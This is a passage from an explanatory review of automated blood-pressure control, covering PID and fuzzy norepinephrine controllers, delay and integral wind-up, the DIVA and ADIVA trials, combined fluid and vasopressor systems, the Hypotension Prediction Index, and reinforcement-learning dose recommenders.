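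Sasaki and colleagues also made the rule correct low pressure more strongly than high pressure. When MAP was more than about 5 mmHg below target, the controller treated the shortfall as roughly 10 mmHg larger. If MAP rose more than 10 mmHg above target, the controller stopped the drug completely, which ends an overdose quickly but carries the usual danger of an abrupt stop.

The researchers set a target of 60 mmHg and lowered the dogs' pressure with a large dose of anaesthetic gas. MAP dipped to a median of 47 and recovered to 58. Between 15 and 30 minutes after the start, it was within 5 mmHg of target for a median of 96% of the time, with an MDAPE of 2.9% and a wobble of 1.3%. These scores exclude the first 15 minutes, when the dip happened. The dog that needed the most norepinephrine was within 5 mmHg of target only 63% of the time. The average dose ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 micrograms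 per kilogram per minute across six healthy animals of the same breed, so one set of gains has to work for animals that need very different doses.

Studies of automated norepinephrine control in major surgery and critical care have not all used PID control alone, although Felippe and colleagues write that they "universally" used PID. Rinehart and colleagues describe their controller as PID combined with rules that limit the infusion rate and how fast it may change, and Coeckelenbergh and colleagues call a later version "predictive and rules-based". The 2008 weaning trial in septic shock used fuzzy logic.

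### How delay turns a strong correction into oscillation

Any of these rules can make pressure swing up and down if it corrects too strongly for the delay in the loop. Suppose a patient's MAP is 50 mmHg and the target is 70. Once a minute, the controller raises the norepinephrine dose enough to close a fixed share of the gap, or lowers it if pressure is too high. Each change takes effect all at once, three minutes later. The table compares a controller that corrects the whole gap each minute with one that corrects a quarter of it. The numbers are illustrative.

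| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gap | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 | 110 | 90 | 50 |
| A quarter of the gap | 50 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 69 | 71 | 73 |

The strong controller's first dose is exactly right. But at minutes 1 and 2 the drug hasn't acted yet and the reading is still 50, so the controller adds the same dose twice more. The pump is then running at three times the rate the patient needs. Pressure passes through the target at minute 3 and reaches 110. The controller then cuts the drug to zero, again before its earlier cuts take effect, and pressure drops back to 50. The cycle repeats every eight minutes for as long as the loop runs. The gentle controller takes longer to reach 70, passes it by 3 mmHg and then settles.

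With a three-minute delay, the swings in this simple loop die out only if the controller corrects less than about 62% of the gap per minute. With a five-minute delay, the limit is about 35%. A controller that corrects half the gap per minute would therefore be stable with one monitor and pump but unstable with a slower pair. Felippe and colleagues warn that a controller tested with one set of delays may be unsafe with another. If a patient responds twice as strongly to the drug, the effect is the same as doubling the correction.

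Smoothing a noisy signal also adds delay. The controller in *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control* used the median of 42 readings, taken every ten seconds over seven minutes. This protected well against flushes and blood draws, but half the readings were more than three and a half minutes old when the controller acted on them.

The published record of one patient in that trial shows both dose and pressure moving in slow waves. The researchers measured about 15 minutes from a peak in the dose to the following peak in pressure. At one change every seven minutes, the controller would typically make two more changes before the first took full effect. The researchers recommended 15-minute intervals for later studies. They also suggested that wave-like dosing suits a drug with such a short half-life, and that it may explain why their patients needed less norepinephrine.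 The trial didn't test this idea, and a delayed control loop also produces such waves when it overcorrects.

### Integral wind-up behind a blocked line

The integral term stores past errors, which causes trouble when the pump can't act on them. Take a patient held at a MAP of 65 mmHg by 0.10 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, all of it ordered by the integral term. The tubing blocks. To keep the sums simple, suppose MAP drops at once to 45 and stays there for 120 seconds. The controller has the beagle gains, without the extra boost for low pressure. The figures are illustrative:

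stored error = 20 mmHg × 120 s = 2,400 mmHg·s

surplus dose = 2,400 × 0.006 × 0.004 ≈ 0.058 micrograms per kilogram per minute

When the line clears, the integral term is 0.158 instead of 0.10. This patient's pressure fell 20 mmHg when 0.10 stopped flowing, so the extra 0.058 would by itself raise it about 12 mmHg above target. The proportional term cuts the dose once pressure passes the target, which limits the overshoot to about 6 mmHg. But the integral term falls only while pressure is above target, and it takes about six minutes to lose two thirds of the excess.

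Six mmHg is harmless to most patients. Longer blockages are more dangerous because the surplus grows with every second. An Alaris pump with the recalled tubing could take 8 minutes 25 seconds to sound its alarm. The same calculation gives a surplus of 0.24 over that time, which is more than twice the patient's true need and is in addition to the drug trapped behind the blockage.

Wind-up can also happen without a blockage. If the pump is already at its maximum and pressure is still low, the error keeps adding up.

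The direct remedy, anti-wind-up, is to stop adding up the error while the pump can't deliver more. *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration* (Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier controller that does this once the infusion reaches its limit. This works only if the controller can detect the limit. During a blockage, before the pump's alarm sounds, it would need another sign, such as several dose increases in a row with no rise in pressure.

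Lopez and colleagues' own PID controller shrinks the stored error whenever MAP is within 5 mmHg of the target. This clears excess stored error as pressure recovers, whatever caused it. It also takes away some of the maintenance dose the patient needs, which may leave pressure slightly low.

Other safeguards limit the damage from wind-up, noise and delay:

- A dead band is a zone around the target in which the controller leaves the dose alone. It stops the pump from chasing changes of 1 or 2 mmHg, but pressure can then sit at the edge of the zone indefinitely.
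- A rate limit, like the 20% cap in the septic shock trial, slows an overdose on the way up, but if it applies equally to cuts, it also slows the way back down.
- A dose ceiling caps the infusion itself. The beagle controller's ceiling was 1 microgram per kilogram per minute, two to seven times what the dogs needed on average, so it would not have stopped either surplus in the example. A lower ceiling catches more errors and also withholds the drug from the patients who need most, so reaching it should bring a clinician to the bedside.

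### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy logic starts from sentences a clinician might say, such as "if pressure is low and not rising, give more", whereas PID gains are numbers that mean little to a nurse. A reading can belong partly to more than one category. With a target of 65 mmHg, a MAP of 62 might count as 60% "low" and 40% "on target". If the rule for "low" is to raise the dose by one step and the rule for "on target" is to leave it unchanged, the controller averages the two by weight and raises the dose by 0.6 of a step. The dose therefore changes smoothly as pressure moves from one category to the next.

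One of Lopez and colleagues' controllers has only five such rules, which use the error and its rate of change. Two rules raise the dose when pressure is below target and isn't already rising. If pressure is rising, the controller waits, even when pressure is still low. Waiting allows for delay by giving the last dose time to work before the controller adds another. If pressure is above target, the controller lowers the dose at three-quarters strength, so that the patient doesn't lose support suddenly. If pressure is on target, it does nothing. The step size doubles when the error is over 30% and halves when it is under 3%.

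The team at the US Army Institute of Surgical Research tested five types of controller, each in an aggressive version that aimed to reach the target pressure in 4 to 6 minutes and a conservative version that aimed for 7 to 10. The "patient" was a loop of tubing with a pump and a motorised valve that raised the pressure in response to simulated norepinephrine. Its behaviour was based on experiments on pigs, as Berard, Lopez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Development of a vasopressor control module for testing hemorrhagic shock resuscitation controllers*. Each 30-minute run simulated a slow bleed, with a starting pressure of 35, 45 or 55 mmHg and a target of 65 mmHg.

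The three best overall scores all went to conservative versions. A fuzzy controller that a neural network had tuned on the pig data came first, and the five-rule controller came second. The aggressive version of the five-rule controller was among the worst, although its steps were only 40% larger (0.035 instead of 0.025 ml a minute). From a start of 55 mmHg, it overshot the target by 21%, or about 14 mmHg. Starting close to the target made overshoot worse, because a controller built to raise pressure quickly had to raise it by only 10 mmHg.

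Not every gently tuned controller did well. One, which waited for each dose to show its effect before adding more, failed to reach the target within half an hour when starting from 35 mmHg. The conservative PID version also finished outside the top five. The ranking is tentative because each controller had only one run at each starting pressure, and the top-ranked controller was trained on the same kind of pig data used to develop the test rig.

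### Two drugs, and a cleverer rule that did worse

When phenylephrine raises blood pressure, the heart often slows in response. If the heart is already beating slowly, a doctor may prefer ephedrine, which raises pressure and speeds up the heart. A team in Singapore built this choice into a controller. *Closed-loop double-vasopressor automated system vs manual bolus vasopressor to treat hypotension* (Sng, Tan and Sia, 2014) describes a version that gave a woman 50 micrograms of phenylephrine every 30 seconds when her systolic pressure fell below 90% of baseline. If her heart rate was also below 60 beats per minute, it gave her 4 mg of ephedrine instead.

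Almost 40% of women treated with a later version, called DIVA (double intravenous vasopressor automated), still became hypotensive at least once. The team tried to improve it by making it start treatment earlier, give larger doses when pressure was very low, and inject faster when pressure was falling. Tan and colleagues compared the new version, ADIVA (advanced DIVA), with DIVA in a randomised trial and analysed data from 94 women. Both systems averaged finger-cuff pressure over ten seconds and locked the pumps for ten seconds after each dose.

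| | DIVA (48 women) | ADIVA (46 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Phenylephrine, by pressure as a share of baseline | 25 micrograms at 90 to 100%; 50 below 90% | 25 micrograms at 90 to 110%; 50 at 80 to 90%; 75 below 80% |
| Injection time | 30 seconds | 4.5 to 13.5 seconds if pressure is falling, 30 if rising |
| MDAPE | 9.5% | 13.1% |
| Wobble | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| Readings within 20% of baseline | 84.9% | 74.2% |
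| Readings below 80% of baseline | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| Women with any reading below 80% | 83.3% | 78.3% |

ADIVA was less precise and less steady than DIVA. Subtracting the low readings from all out-of-range readings shows that about 17% of ADIVA's readings were too high, compared with 9% of DIVA's. So most of ADIVA's additional out-of-range readings were too high, though it also had more low readings.

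The trial's main outcome, in the last row of the table, hardly differed between the groups, but it is a poor measure here because continuous recording counted dips that lasted only a few seconds. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 39% of women on DIVA would have a low reading, a figure from an earlier study that recorded pressure once a minute. With continuous recording, the figure for the same system doubled.

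Felippe and colleagues blame ADIVA's response to the trend. With a finger cuff, a pressure slope measured over ten seconds can come from a movement or a breath, and the controller then injects quickly to stop a fall that isn't happening. Phenylephrine also takes one to three minutes to act, and the direction of pressure over the last ten seconds poorly predicts where it will be by then.

Fast injection also leaves less time between doses. If pressure was very low and still falling, ADIVA could give 75 micrograms in 13.5 seconds, wait ten seconds and repeat, for a total of about 190 micrograms a minute. DIVA could give at most 75 micrograms a minute. ADIVA could therefore give far more drug before the first dose had shown any effect, as the strong controller did in the table of minutes.

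Tan and colleagues emphasize the early dosing more. ADIVA treated women whose pressure was still up to 10% above baseline, which would raise their pressure further. They also point out that ADIVA did not treat short dips during an injection or the ten-second lock, so the larger doses could do little to help.

None of these explanations fits the reported doses well. ADIVA gave a median total of 100 micrograms of phenylephrine, compared with 150 for DIVA. A system that treats any pressure below 110% of baseline, and can repeat a 25-microgram dose within 40 seconds, should have given several times as much in the 21 minutes before a typical delivery. There is also reason for caution about the paper's other tables. The mean pH of umbilical artery blood in the DIVA group is listed as 5.8, with a standard deviation of 3.0. Healthy newborns can't have a pH that low, and it looks as if someone entered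 missing samples as zero.

The choice of drug probably had little effect on the result, because at least three quarters of the women in each group got no ephedrine. ADIVA changed the starting point, the dose and the speed together, so the trial can't show which change caused the harm. Testing the fast injection alone, with a cleaner signal from an arterial line, would show whether following the trend is a bad idea in itself or only with a finger cuff.

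## Adding fluids and further drugs, and finding the cause of low pressure

A well-tuned controller can hold MAP on target and still give the wrong treatment, because very different illnesses produce the same pressure. Three invented patients show this, using the relation MAP ≈ cardiac output × resistance:

| Problem | Cardiac output (litres per minute) | Resistance (mmHg per litre per minute) | MAP (mmHg) | Main treatment |
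|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 3.0 | 18 | 54 | Stop the bleeding and replace the blood |
| Failing heart | 2.7 | 20 | 54 | Strengthen the heartbeat or treat what weakened it |
| Dilated vessels | 6.0 | 9 | 54 | Vasopressor |

A norepinephrine controller gives the same drug whether low pressure comes from dilated vessels, bleeding or a failing heart. The drug suits patients with dilated vessels. In a bleeding patient, it raises pressure without replacing any blood, and in a patient with a failing heart, it makes the heart pump against even more resistance.

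Patients with sepsis can have low blood pressure for different reasons. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (Michard, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that sorted 360 patients with septic shock by heart ultrasound and clinical signs. Seventy were still short of fluid, 81 had a failing right ventricle and 64 had a weak left ventricle. Half of those with a weak left ventricle died in intensive care, compared with 21% of the patients whose circulation staff had already restored. By this classification, about 60% of the patients had an important problem that a vasopressor alone would have left untreated.

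### A hidden bleed at 70 mmHg

Suppose a patient is in intensive care after bowel surgery, and a controller is holding MAP at 70 mmHg with norepinephrine at 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute (both figures are illustrative). A blood vessel in the abdomen then starts to bleed.

| Minute | Cardiac output (litres per minute) | Resistance | MAP (mmHg) | Norepinephrine (micrograms/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
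| 0 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 70 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 70 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 70 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 3.5 | 20.0 | 70 | 0.22 |
| 80 | 3.0 | 23.3 | 70 | 0.30 |

Time in target is 100%, and MDAPE and wobble are both zero, but the organs have lost 40% of their blood flow. Because the controller keeps MAP on target, an ordinary alarm at 65 never sounds. If resistance had stayed at 14, MAP would have dropped to 63 by minute 20 and to 42 by minute 80. A real patient's reflexes would narrow the vessels and slow the fall, but the alarm would still have sounded at some point.

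The warning sign is a sixfold rise in the dose. The dose doubles a few minutes after minute 20 and passes 0.2 at about minute 54. Under the Brighton guideline, the nurse consults a senior colleague when either happens. A nurse who titrates by hand makes each increase herself, so she has several chances to wonder why the patient needs it. A controller makes the same increases without involving anyone, so its screen should show the dose trend next to the pressure, and an alarm should sound when the dose climbs while the pressure stays steady. A dose ceiling of 0.2 would also reveal the bleed, but only after nearly an hour, when the pressure started to fall.

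A rising dose shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the cause. Worsening sepsis, deeper sedation, a weakening heart or a transducer that has slipped too high can all produce the same rise. A blocked line looks different, because pressure falls while the ordered dose climbs. The staff or the machine must measure blood flow to tell the other causes apart.

### Will fluid help?

Automated fluid systems usually measure stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart ejects with each beat. Fluid increases stroke volume only up to a point, after which stroke volume barely changes and the extra fluid leaks into the lungs and other tissues. The system therefore has to estimate whether more fluid would still increase stroke volume.

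On a ventilator, each breath raises the pressure in the chest and briefly reduces the blood returning to the heart. An underfilled heart reacts strongly to this, and its stroke volume swings with every breath:

stroke volume variation (%) = 100 × (largest − smallest) ÷ average

If stroke volume swings between 60 and 70 ml, the variation is about 15%. Clinicians often judge that fluid will probably help when the variation is above 12 or 13%. The measure works only with a regular heartbeat and steady mechanical breaths, so it fails in atrial fibrillation and in many patients who breathe on their own.

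If a patient's vessels are very relaxed, fluid can increase stroke volume but hardly raise MAP. Dynamic arterial elastance estimates how much pressure will rise with stroke volume. It is the breath-to-breath variation in pulse pressure (systolic minus diastolic pressure) divided by the variation in stroke volume. A low ratio suggests that the patient needs a vasopressor as well as fluid.

Because these are only predictions, careful protocols give a small amount of fluid and check the result. In a 2025 lung-surgery trial that *Year in Review 2025* summarises, doctors gave a bolus when stroke volume variation was 12% or more, and gave more only if stroke volume then rose by at least 10%. If fluid failed and cardiac output was low, they started dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. If output was adequate but MAP was still 65 or lower, they used a vasopressor. These steps address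 the causes in the opening table in turn, and a computer could follow them.

### An automated drip under anaesthesia

Matsuki, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, used a simpler rule in 79 fairly healthy patients at two Japanese hospitals. Soon after each patient fell asleep, the system compared MAP with an estimate of stroke volume, adjusted for body size, and calculated how much pressure went with each millilitre. This ratio is the effective arterial elastance, a different quantity from dynamic arterial elastance despite the name:

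elastance = MAP ÷ stroke volume index

stroke volume threshold = 65 ÷ elastance

For a patient with a MAP of 85 and an index of 42.5, elastance is 2.0 and the threshold is 32.5. Suppose MAP later falls to 60. If the index is 40, the heart is ejecting plenty of blood and the vessels have relaxed, so the system gives 100 micrograms of phenylephrine and doesn't change the drip rate. If the index has dropped to 28, the system also increases the drip rate to 1,200 ml an hour.

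The rule separates dilated vessels from low flow, but it doesn't separate lack of fluid from a weak heart or check whether stroke volume rises after a test dose. Instead, the system limited treatment by handing control back to the anaesthetist after five phenylephrine doses in a row had failed to restore pressure, after half an hour of fast infusion (600 ml), or when the patient had received a set volume for their weight. It could not restart after that. Five failed doses are a sensible trigger because a patient who doesn't respond to a vasopressor may have a problem it can't fix. This happened in 5 of the 39 patients in the automatic group.

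The trial randomised patients to this system or to an anaesthetist who set the drip. MAP was at or above 65 for 82.0% of the time with the system and 79.9% with the anaesthetist. The trial was designed to show that the system was no more than five percentage points worse, which is equivalent to nine minutes of a three-hour operation. It succeeded narrowly, since the confidence interval reached 4.7 points in the anaesthetist's favour.

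Both groups received phenylephrine automatically, so the comparison is only between automatic and manual fluid delivery. The two groups got similar amounts of fluid (949 ml with the machine and 1,054 ml by hand), but the machine may have timed it better, since stroke volume was below the threshold for 33% of the time in the automatic group and 56% in the manual group. However, that result came from the same monitor that guided the machine, and the anaesthetists were not aiming for the machine's threshold.

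The patients still spent nearly a fifth of the operation below 65 mmHg, which is a lot for a system meant to prevent low pressure. The system acted only after pressure fell below 65, and the arm cuff took a reading only every two and a half minutes. The trial also excluded operations with an expected blood loss of a litre or more, and average loss was under 100 ml, so it can't show how the rule behaves during a serious bleed.

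### Norepinephrine, vasopressin and fluid in one controller

A fluid system and a vasopressor controller can work side by side, as in the combined trial that Joosten's group published in 2021. The group behind the beagle controller built a single system that estimates the cause of low pressure and divides the treatment accordingly. They tested it in eight beagles with shock from endotoxin, a bacterial poison that causes some of the changes seen in sepsis (Sasaki, Uemura and colleagues, 2026, *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy*).

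The user sets two targets, one for MAP and one for cardiac output. From MAP, an estimate of cardiac output and the pressure in the large veins, the system calculates three quantities:

- Systemic vascular resistance, which falls when arteries dilate.
- Stressed blood volume, the part of the blood that stretches the vessel walls and so pushes blood back to the heart. It falls when a patient bleeds, and also when veins relax and hold more blood without stretching.
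- The slope of the heart's response to filling, which flattens when the heart weakens.

Once a minute, the system calculates the resistance and stressed volume needed to bring pressure and output to their targets. A proportional-integral rule (PID without the derivative term) adjusts norepinephrine to correct the resistance. An on-off rule runs fluid at 800 ml an hour whenever stressed volume is at or below its target. If norepinephrine exceeds 1.0 microgram per kilogram per minute, the system adds vasopressin, a hormone that narrows vessels by a different route. It withdraws the vasopressin in steps once norepinephrine is below 0.5 and pressure is no more than 5 mmHg below target.

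| Median value | Before endotoxin | In shock | After 60 minutes of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP (mmHg) | 82 | 52 | 72 |
| Cardiac output (ml per minute per kg) | 132 | 90 | 130 |
| Lactate (mg per decilitre) | 21 | 36 | 26 |

Lactate builds up when tissues run short of oxygen, among other reasons, so its fall suggests that the dogs' organs benefited. MAP passed 65 mmHg after a median of 3.8 minutes. MDAPE was 4.0% for pressure and 3.5% for estimated output. When the researchers switched the system off, pressure and flow collapsed.

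The table also shows why the second target matters. From the healthy state to shock, MAP fell by 37% and cardiac output by 32%, so the drop in pressure came mostly from reduced flow. The researchers found no significant change in resistance, although they had intended to model shock caused by dilated vessels. A controller that used only MAP would have treated these dogs with norepinephrine alone. This one also gave a median of 26 ml of fluid per kilogram, equivalent to 1.8 litres in a 70 kg person.

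Vasopressin seemed to reduce the need for norepinephrine, whose median rate fell from 1.33 to 0.69 in the 20 minutes after vasopressin started. The dogs were also receiving fluid during that time, and all of them received vasopressin, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall vasopressin caused.

The weak point is the estimate of cardiac output, which a machine-learning program derives from the shape of the pressure wave. It typically ran 12 ml per minute per kilogram too high, and individual readings ranged from about 14% too low to 33% too high. An error here changes the diagnosis. Take a patient with a MAP of 70, a venous pressure of 5 and a true output of 4 litres a minute:

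true resistance = (70 − 5) ÷ 4 ≈ 16

resistance if the monitor reads 5 litres = (70 − 5) ÷ 5 = 13

If the monitor reads cardiac output too high, the system treats the vessels as more dilated than they are, gives more norepinephrine and holds back fluid. If the monitor reads too low, the patient gets too much fluid and too little norepinephrine. Sasaki and colleagues allowed for the usual error by setting the output target at 132 instead of 120. They had also calibrated the monitor in each dog against a flow probe around the aorta, which required opening the chest.

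The test lasted an hour, used young dogs with healthy hearts, and did not compare the system with manual care. The system estimates the heart's response but has no drug to strengthen the heart, although weak hearts are common in people with septic shock.

Even perfect control of pressure and flow can hide a bleed. If the controller replaces lost blood with saline, stressed volume, cardiac output and MAP all stay on target while the blood becomes more dilute. At an output of 5 litres a minute, a drop in haemoglobin from 120 to 84 grams per litre cuts oxygen delivery from about 800 to 560 ml a minute. The warning signs would then be the total fluid given and the haemoglobin level, so both need their own alarm limits.

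### Four drugs during heart surgery

During heart surgery, pressure can also go too high. A system called CLAPS adjusted four drugs at once: norepinephrine, phenylephrine, epinephrine (which also stimulates the heart) and nitroglycerin (which relaxes vessels and lowers pressure). It had targets for both MAP and heart rate. According to Felippe and colleagues, MAP was within 20% of target for 79.4% of the operation, compared with 65.5% under manual control. MDAPE was 9 with the system and 15.5 without it, while wobble hardly differed (7 and 8).

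With a target of 70 mmHg, that range extends down to 56, so a patient could spend the whole operation below 65 and still count as in range. Heart rate helps in choosing a drug but is a poor guide to the cause of low pressure, because it tends to rise with bleeding, pain and fever, and may not rise when a patient on beta-blockers bleeds.

More drugs also make the controller's mistakes harder to find. If pressure climbs after it has raised epinephrine and cut nitroglycerin, the record doesn't show which change was responsible. The settings for one drug also depend on the effects of the others. Felippe and colleagues report that CLAPS needed extensive configuration before surgery and continuous oversight during it, which makes it less useful if the purpose is to free the anaesthetist's attention.

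### The Hypotension Prediction Index

A controller could also try to act before pressure falls. The best-known tool for predicting a fall is the Hypotension Prediction Index, the Edwards Lifesciences alarm. Its developers examined 3,022 features of the arterial pressure wave and about 2.6 million combinations of them, and kept 23. A logistic regression weights the features and converts their sum into a probability, expressed as a score from 0 to 100. The company has not published the features or the weights.

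In the original validation, the index distinguished moments five minutes before a hypotensive episode from stable moments with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen moment before an episode scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, traced much of that accuracy to how the developers chose the stable moments. Each stable moment came from the middle of a half-hour in which MAP stayed above 75 mmHg, while the moments before hypotension could have any MAP. Every reading below 75 in the resulting data therefore preceded an episode, so a rule that predicted hypotension whenever MAP was below 75 would never raise a false alarm.

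*Hypotension prediction index is equally effective* reports that, in ordinary surgical data, about 33 of every 100 alarms at a MAP of 72 come before hypotension. The original selection would have excluded the other 67 as neither stable nor hypotensive, so the alarm would have appeared to be right every time. The developers also trained the index on data selected this way, so it probably learned to rely more on current MAP and less on the rest of the wave.

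Davies, Sessler and colleagues replied in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (2024). Five of the 14 authors were Edwards employees by the time it appeared. The team reanalysed 2,022 patients in the forward direction, taking each reading outside an episode of hypotension and checking whether one followed. The index's AUC at five minutes fell only from 0.957 to 0.923, so the selection had inflated its accuracy somewhat, but the index remained accurate. The team concluded that it is highly useful. Their results also support the critics, because MAP alone, which every monitor already shows, was just as accurate, with an AUC of 0.932.

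The choice of alarm rule matters more than the choice between the index and MAP. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, compared alarms in 91 operations with 448 hypotensive episodes:

| Alarm | Average warning before hypotension | Alarms followed by hypotension | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
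| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 56% | 1.1% |
| Index reaches 85 | 2.4 minutes | 31% | 1.1% |
| MAP falls below 72 | 2.2 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
| MAP falls below 75 | 3.5 minutes | 20% | 3.0% |

Waiting 40 seconds before alarming nearly doubled the share of the index's alarms that were correct. When the researchers added the same wait to the MAP alarm, the differences between the two alarms largely disappeared. They also tried predicting MAP by extending its recent slope in a straight line. Over five minutes, this missed 96% of episodes, which suggests, as ADIVA did, that a short trend predicts pressure poorly.

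A warning of two and a half minutes is less useful for a norepinephrine controller than for an anaesthetist with a syringe in hand, because a change in the infusion takes longer than that to act. Since the index reaches 85 at a MAP of roughly 71 to 73, a controller that started treatment at that score would behave much like one with a higher MAP target, and raising the target is simpler.

Higher treatment thresholds have drawbacks. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* reports a trial of 99 patients in which the group treated according to the index had less hypotension, but also had more high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine. Some alarms appear false only because a doctor treated the patient in time to prevent hypotension. But Michard and colleagues report that 38% of alarms were false even in a study that hid the index from clinicians.

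In trials so far, using the index has reduced low blood pressure without clearly improving patients' outcomes. Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*, pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients. Treatment guided by the index cut the time spent below 65 mmHg by about 20 minutes. It had no clear effect on kidney injury (odds ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.13), complications or deaths.

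The largest of those trials, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), included 917 patients in 28 hospitals. When the index passed 80, doctors looked for the cause using stroke volume variation, dynamic elastance, resistance and a measure of the heart's force, then gave 250 ml of fluid or a suitable drug. Moderate or severe kidney injury followed in 6.1% of patients treated this way and 7.0% of those who had usual care. But the trial didn't record blood pressure during surgery or whether doctors followed the protocol, so the pooled pressure results come entirely from the seven small trials, while this one supplies most of the patients behind the kidney result. The protocol may have barely changed treatment in the large trial, or it may have reduced hypotension without protecting the kidneys.

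None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the prediction, because patients in the index group also got a treatment protocol. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index* (2026) is the protocol for a trial that compares the index with a plain MAP alarm, which is the comparison most likely to show whether the 23 features add anything.

### Learning doses from old records

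All the systems so far follow rules that people wrote. Reinforcement learning derives the rule from data. The program sorts each patient's condition into states, looks at which treatments (actions) doctors gave and what happened next, and attaches a reward to the outcome. It then estimates the value of each action in each state:

value = immediate reward + γ × value of the best action in the next state

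The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later outcomes. With a reward of 100 for survival ten steps ahead, a γ of 0.99 gives it a present value of about 90, and a γ of 0.5 gives it about 0.1. A program with a low γ would mostly select treatments for short-term gains, such as a better blood pressure, if those also earn a reward.

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Every four hours, it chose one of five fluid doses and one of five vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a 2020 review, describes a related system by Raghu and colleagues with similar dose combinations and a reward for survival. Both teams reported that mortality was lowest when the doctors' doses had matched the program's.

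That finding sounds like evidence of benefit, but it can appear when the dose makes no difference at all. Imagine 100 mildly ill patients, of whom 10% die, and 100 severely ill ones, of whom 50% die, whatever the dose. Doctors' doses match the program's in 80 of the mild cases and 40 of the severe ones, since very sick patients tend to get extreme doses:

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Deaths | Mortality |
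|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose matched | 80 | 40 | 8 + 20 = 28 | 23% |
| Dose differed | 20 | 60 | 2 + 30 = 32 | 40% |

Researchers adjust for severity to remove this bias, but they can adjust only for what the record contains. Missing information can also distort what the program learns. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* found that its learned programs consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Some of those doctors had probably agreed with the family to stop treatment. If the data don't include that decision, the program can wrongly learn that the patients died because they didn't get vasopressors.

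Another approach estimates what would have happened under the program's policy by giving more weight to patients whose treatment matched it. But few patients' treatment matches it for long. In *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, the program and the doctors agreed on 59% of decisions about steroids in sepsis. If they agreed at that rate on each of ten independent decisions, only about one patient in 200 would have treatment that matched on all ten, and the estimate would depend on those few patients.

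The 2025 OVISS study examined the narrower question of when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine in septic shock. With more than 14,000 patients, it projected lower odds of death if the program had guided the decision (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). *ABC'S of AI*, a critique of the study, discusses the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain such a result away. The E-value here is 1.46, so a factor that was 1.46 times as common among patients treated the program's way, and that improved survival to a similar degree, could account for the whole benefit. Better staffing could plausibly be such a factor, if well-staffed units both add vasopressin sooner and lose fewer patients.

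Only a prospective trial can settle this, and developers have been slow to run such trials. A 2022 editorial, *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, made the point about a fluid recommender whose results were based on agreement with past care. Four years later, a ventilator recommender called VentPilot was presented with the same kind of evidence. Patients whose care had resembled its advice spent 3.1 to 5.0 more days alive and off the ventilator. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that nobody had assigned these patients to that care.

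Experiments in which doctors respond to AI advice measure the doctors' behaviour, not patients' survival. No randomised trial of a learned fluid or vasopressor recommender in septic shock seems to have reported results by late 2026. Such a trial could show the recommendation to a random half of the treating teams and record both the advice and the dose each team gave. If both groups gave similar doses, similar death rates would be weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

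## Judging whether closed-loop control helps patients

Closed-loop norepinephrine is worth having if the controller holds blood pressure closer to the target than nurses and doctors do, and if patients benefit from the closer control, for instance by surviving more often or keeping their kidney function. Small trials give fairly good evidence that the controller holds pressure closer, though most of them followed each patient for only a few hours. No trial has been large enough to show whether patients benefit, and most of the indirect evidence is discouraging.

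### Two hours after surgery

In *Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion* (2022), researchers randomised 40 patients who had just arrived in intensive care after heart surgery. A controller ran the norepinephrine pump in one group and the ICU nurse ran it in the other, both with a target MAP of 65 to 75 mmHg. The same software guided fluid treatment in both groups, so the main difference was whether the controller or the nurse adjusted the drug.

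| Median over two hours | Controller | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Time below 65 mmHg | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Time at 65 to 75 mmHg | 95% | 66% |
| Time above 75 mmHg with norepinephrine running | 3.2% | 20.6% |
| Changes to the infusion rate | 581 | 13 |

The typical patient spent less than two minutes below 65 mmHg with the controller and 15 minutes with the nurse. The controller changed the dose about every 12 seconds and the nurses about every nine minutes. Even the nurses made changes much more often than in ordinary ICU care, where Yapps and colleagues found 75 minutes between recorded dose changes. Part of the difference is that pressure is unusually unstable just after heart surgery, but the nurses probably also paid more attention than usual because they were in a trial. If so, the trial understates how much a controller would improve on routine care.

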